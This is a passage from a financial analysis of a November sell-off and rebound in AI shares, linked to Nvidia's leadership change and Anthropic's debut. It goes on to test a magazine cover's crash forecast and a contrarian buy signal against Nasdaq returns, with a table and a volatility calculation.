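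Anthropic's debut fits Friday's fall better, because its shares gave up their early gain on the market's worst day of the week. But the market may have pulled Anthropic down rather than the other way round, and the Nasdaq had already lost about 5% between Monday and Thursday.

The main evidence that Huang's departure caused AI shares to fall is that the Nasdaq-100 gained more than $2 trillion in a day when he came back. Hardly anything else had changed over that weekend. AI companies had the same debts, and their customers were paying the same prices. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, told Reuters that this showed Huang was "uniquely important" to Nvidia and to AI shares.

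That goes too far, because Huang had resigned before the week began and Nvidia's shares fell only 2% on the second day after the announcement. Most of the loss came later, although the new chair may have dashed some hopes on the 17th by saying that the board did not intend to bring him back. The rebound also lifted companies whose sales hardly depend on who runs Nvidia, such as Tesla, which rose 11.5%.

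Nvidia's gain of $954 billion was a rise of 31.5%, so the company was worth about $3.0 trillion on 20 November. Before its 23% fall it was worth about $3.9 trillion, which means it lost roughly $900 billion during the week. That is less than a quarter of the $4 trillion that companies on the Nasdaq lost together.

Mark Hackett, the chief market strategist at Nationwide, doubted that the fall or the rebound reflected any change in what Nvidia was worth. He described "trillions of dollars moving on emotion, not fundamentals".

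Croucher blamed the industry's dependence on borrowed money for the fall, and Baker noted that many people in the technology industry blamed slowing revenue growth. These are the most serious long-term problems, but neither was new. Anthropic had reported slower growth on 2 November, and the central banks had been tracking the hyperscalers' debts for months. Old worries can't by themselves explain why shares fell when they did, though they can make investors react more strongly to the next piece of bad news.

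The fall on 4 December is better evidence that finance matters. The news that day was about revenue, and the worst losses were at neoclouds and at Oracle, which need customers such as OpenAI to pay their bills. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, as 蔡鎤銘 points out. Worry about OpenAI's ability to pay would produce this pattern, which looks very different from the general selling two weeks earlier.

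Most plausibly, doubts about debt and revenue had made investors nervous, and the trouble at Nvidia and Anthropic's debut determined when they sold. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, also thought several causes had combined, and called it a "perfect storm". On Friday 20 November he told clients that selling would be a mistake, and by Monday evening that looked like good advice. His name is on a fund that holds AI shares, so he was unlikely to recommend selling.

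### What The Economist published next

*The Economist* published "How much more air can come out of the AI trade?" on Sunday 22 November. On Monday the Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025. The magazine was still pessimistic on Wednesday the 25th, when it published an article whose headline called Huang's return a "bail-out" and predicted that the AI boom would need more of them. The summary said that his return had "done little to quell Wall Street's terror".

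"Terror" was a strong word for a market that had just risen 6.5% in a day, but investors were still nervous. The VIX, which measures how much traders expect share prices to move, fell by about a quarter on 23 November but still closed at 26.62, compared with about 16 in mid-October. The headline's prediction is also vaguer than the cover's. It has no deadline, and another bail-out could mean a government loan, a rescue by a larger company or another phone call from the president.

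An investor who bought the Nasdaq at the last close before the cover appeared had lost 3.8% by 4 December, while one who bought at the last close before the magazine's article of 22 November had gained 6.9%. Both articles were gloomy, so an investor can make the contrarian theory look right or wrong by choosing which one counts as the signal.

### Was the forecast right, or the buy signal?

Share prices have fallen since the cover, as the forecast predicted, but so far by much too little to count as a crash. Investors who treated the cover as a signal to buy have lost money. The table judges both the forecast and the buy signal against the Nasdaq, using the earlier definition of a crash as a close 30% below the index's level on 13 November.

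| Period after 13 November | Nasdaq | Crash forecast | Buy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, to 20 November | −10.0% | a third of the way to a crash | losing badly |
| Six trading days, to 23 November | −4.2% | about a seventh of the way | losing |
| Three weeks, to 4 December | −3.8% | about an eighth of the way | losing |

A score after a single day would be meaningless, as the second row shows. The loss measured on Monday 23 November is less than half the loss measured on Friday, one trading day earlier.

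Returns also depended on what investors bought. An investor who bought Nvidia's shares at the close on 13 November was slightly ahead on the 23rd, while one who bought a fund tracking the Nasdaq was still 4% behind. 三立新聞網 described people as eager to buy at the bottom, but they didn't all mean the same shares, and few said how long they planned to wait.

Borrowing would have magnified an investor's losses in the first week. Suppose an investor put in $10,000, borrowed another $10,000 and bought $20,000 of a Nasdaq fund. By 20 November the investment was worth $18,000, leaving the investor with $8,000 after subtracting the loan, a loss of 20%. The lender might have demanded repayment that Friday, just before prices jumped.

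The forecast's details have held up no better than its headline. According to 臺灣郵報, the cover story predicted that the first companies to fail would most likely be neoclouds, data-centre developers and start-ups that constantly need new money, rather than Google or Microsoft. Neoclouds' shares fell furthest on 4 December, but a company can lose much of its market value and still pay its debts. The investment forecast can't be checked until companies report their 2027 spending.

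### Why it is too early to judge

The studies of magazine covers found their clearest results after about a year, but only 14 trading days had passed by 4 December. Over such a short time, ordinary daily movements in share prices are much larger than any effect the cover is likely to have.

The VIX gives a rough idea of how large. A reading of 26.62 means that traders expect the S&P 500's movement over a year to be within about 27% in either direction roughly two times out of three. The range for a shorter period shrinks with the square root of time, and a year has about 252 trading days:

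26.62% × √(14 ÷ 252) ≈ 6.3%

A rise or fall of up to 6% in three weeks would therefore have been unremarkable, and the S&P 500's actual loss was 3.5%.

In the Citi study, buying after gloomy covers gained an average of 18% over a year. Spread evenly, that would be about 1% in 14 trading days, too little to distinguish from normal movements six times as large. Over a full year, the gain would be easier to detect, but at 18% it would still be smaller than normal movements of 27%. Even then, this cover will add only one result to a small sample.

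The year ends with the close on Friday 12 November 2027. By then, the Nasdaq has to rise 3.9% from its level on 4 December for someone who bought at the last close before the cover to be in profit, or fall another 27% to meet the test for a crash.
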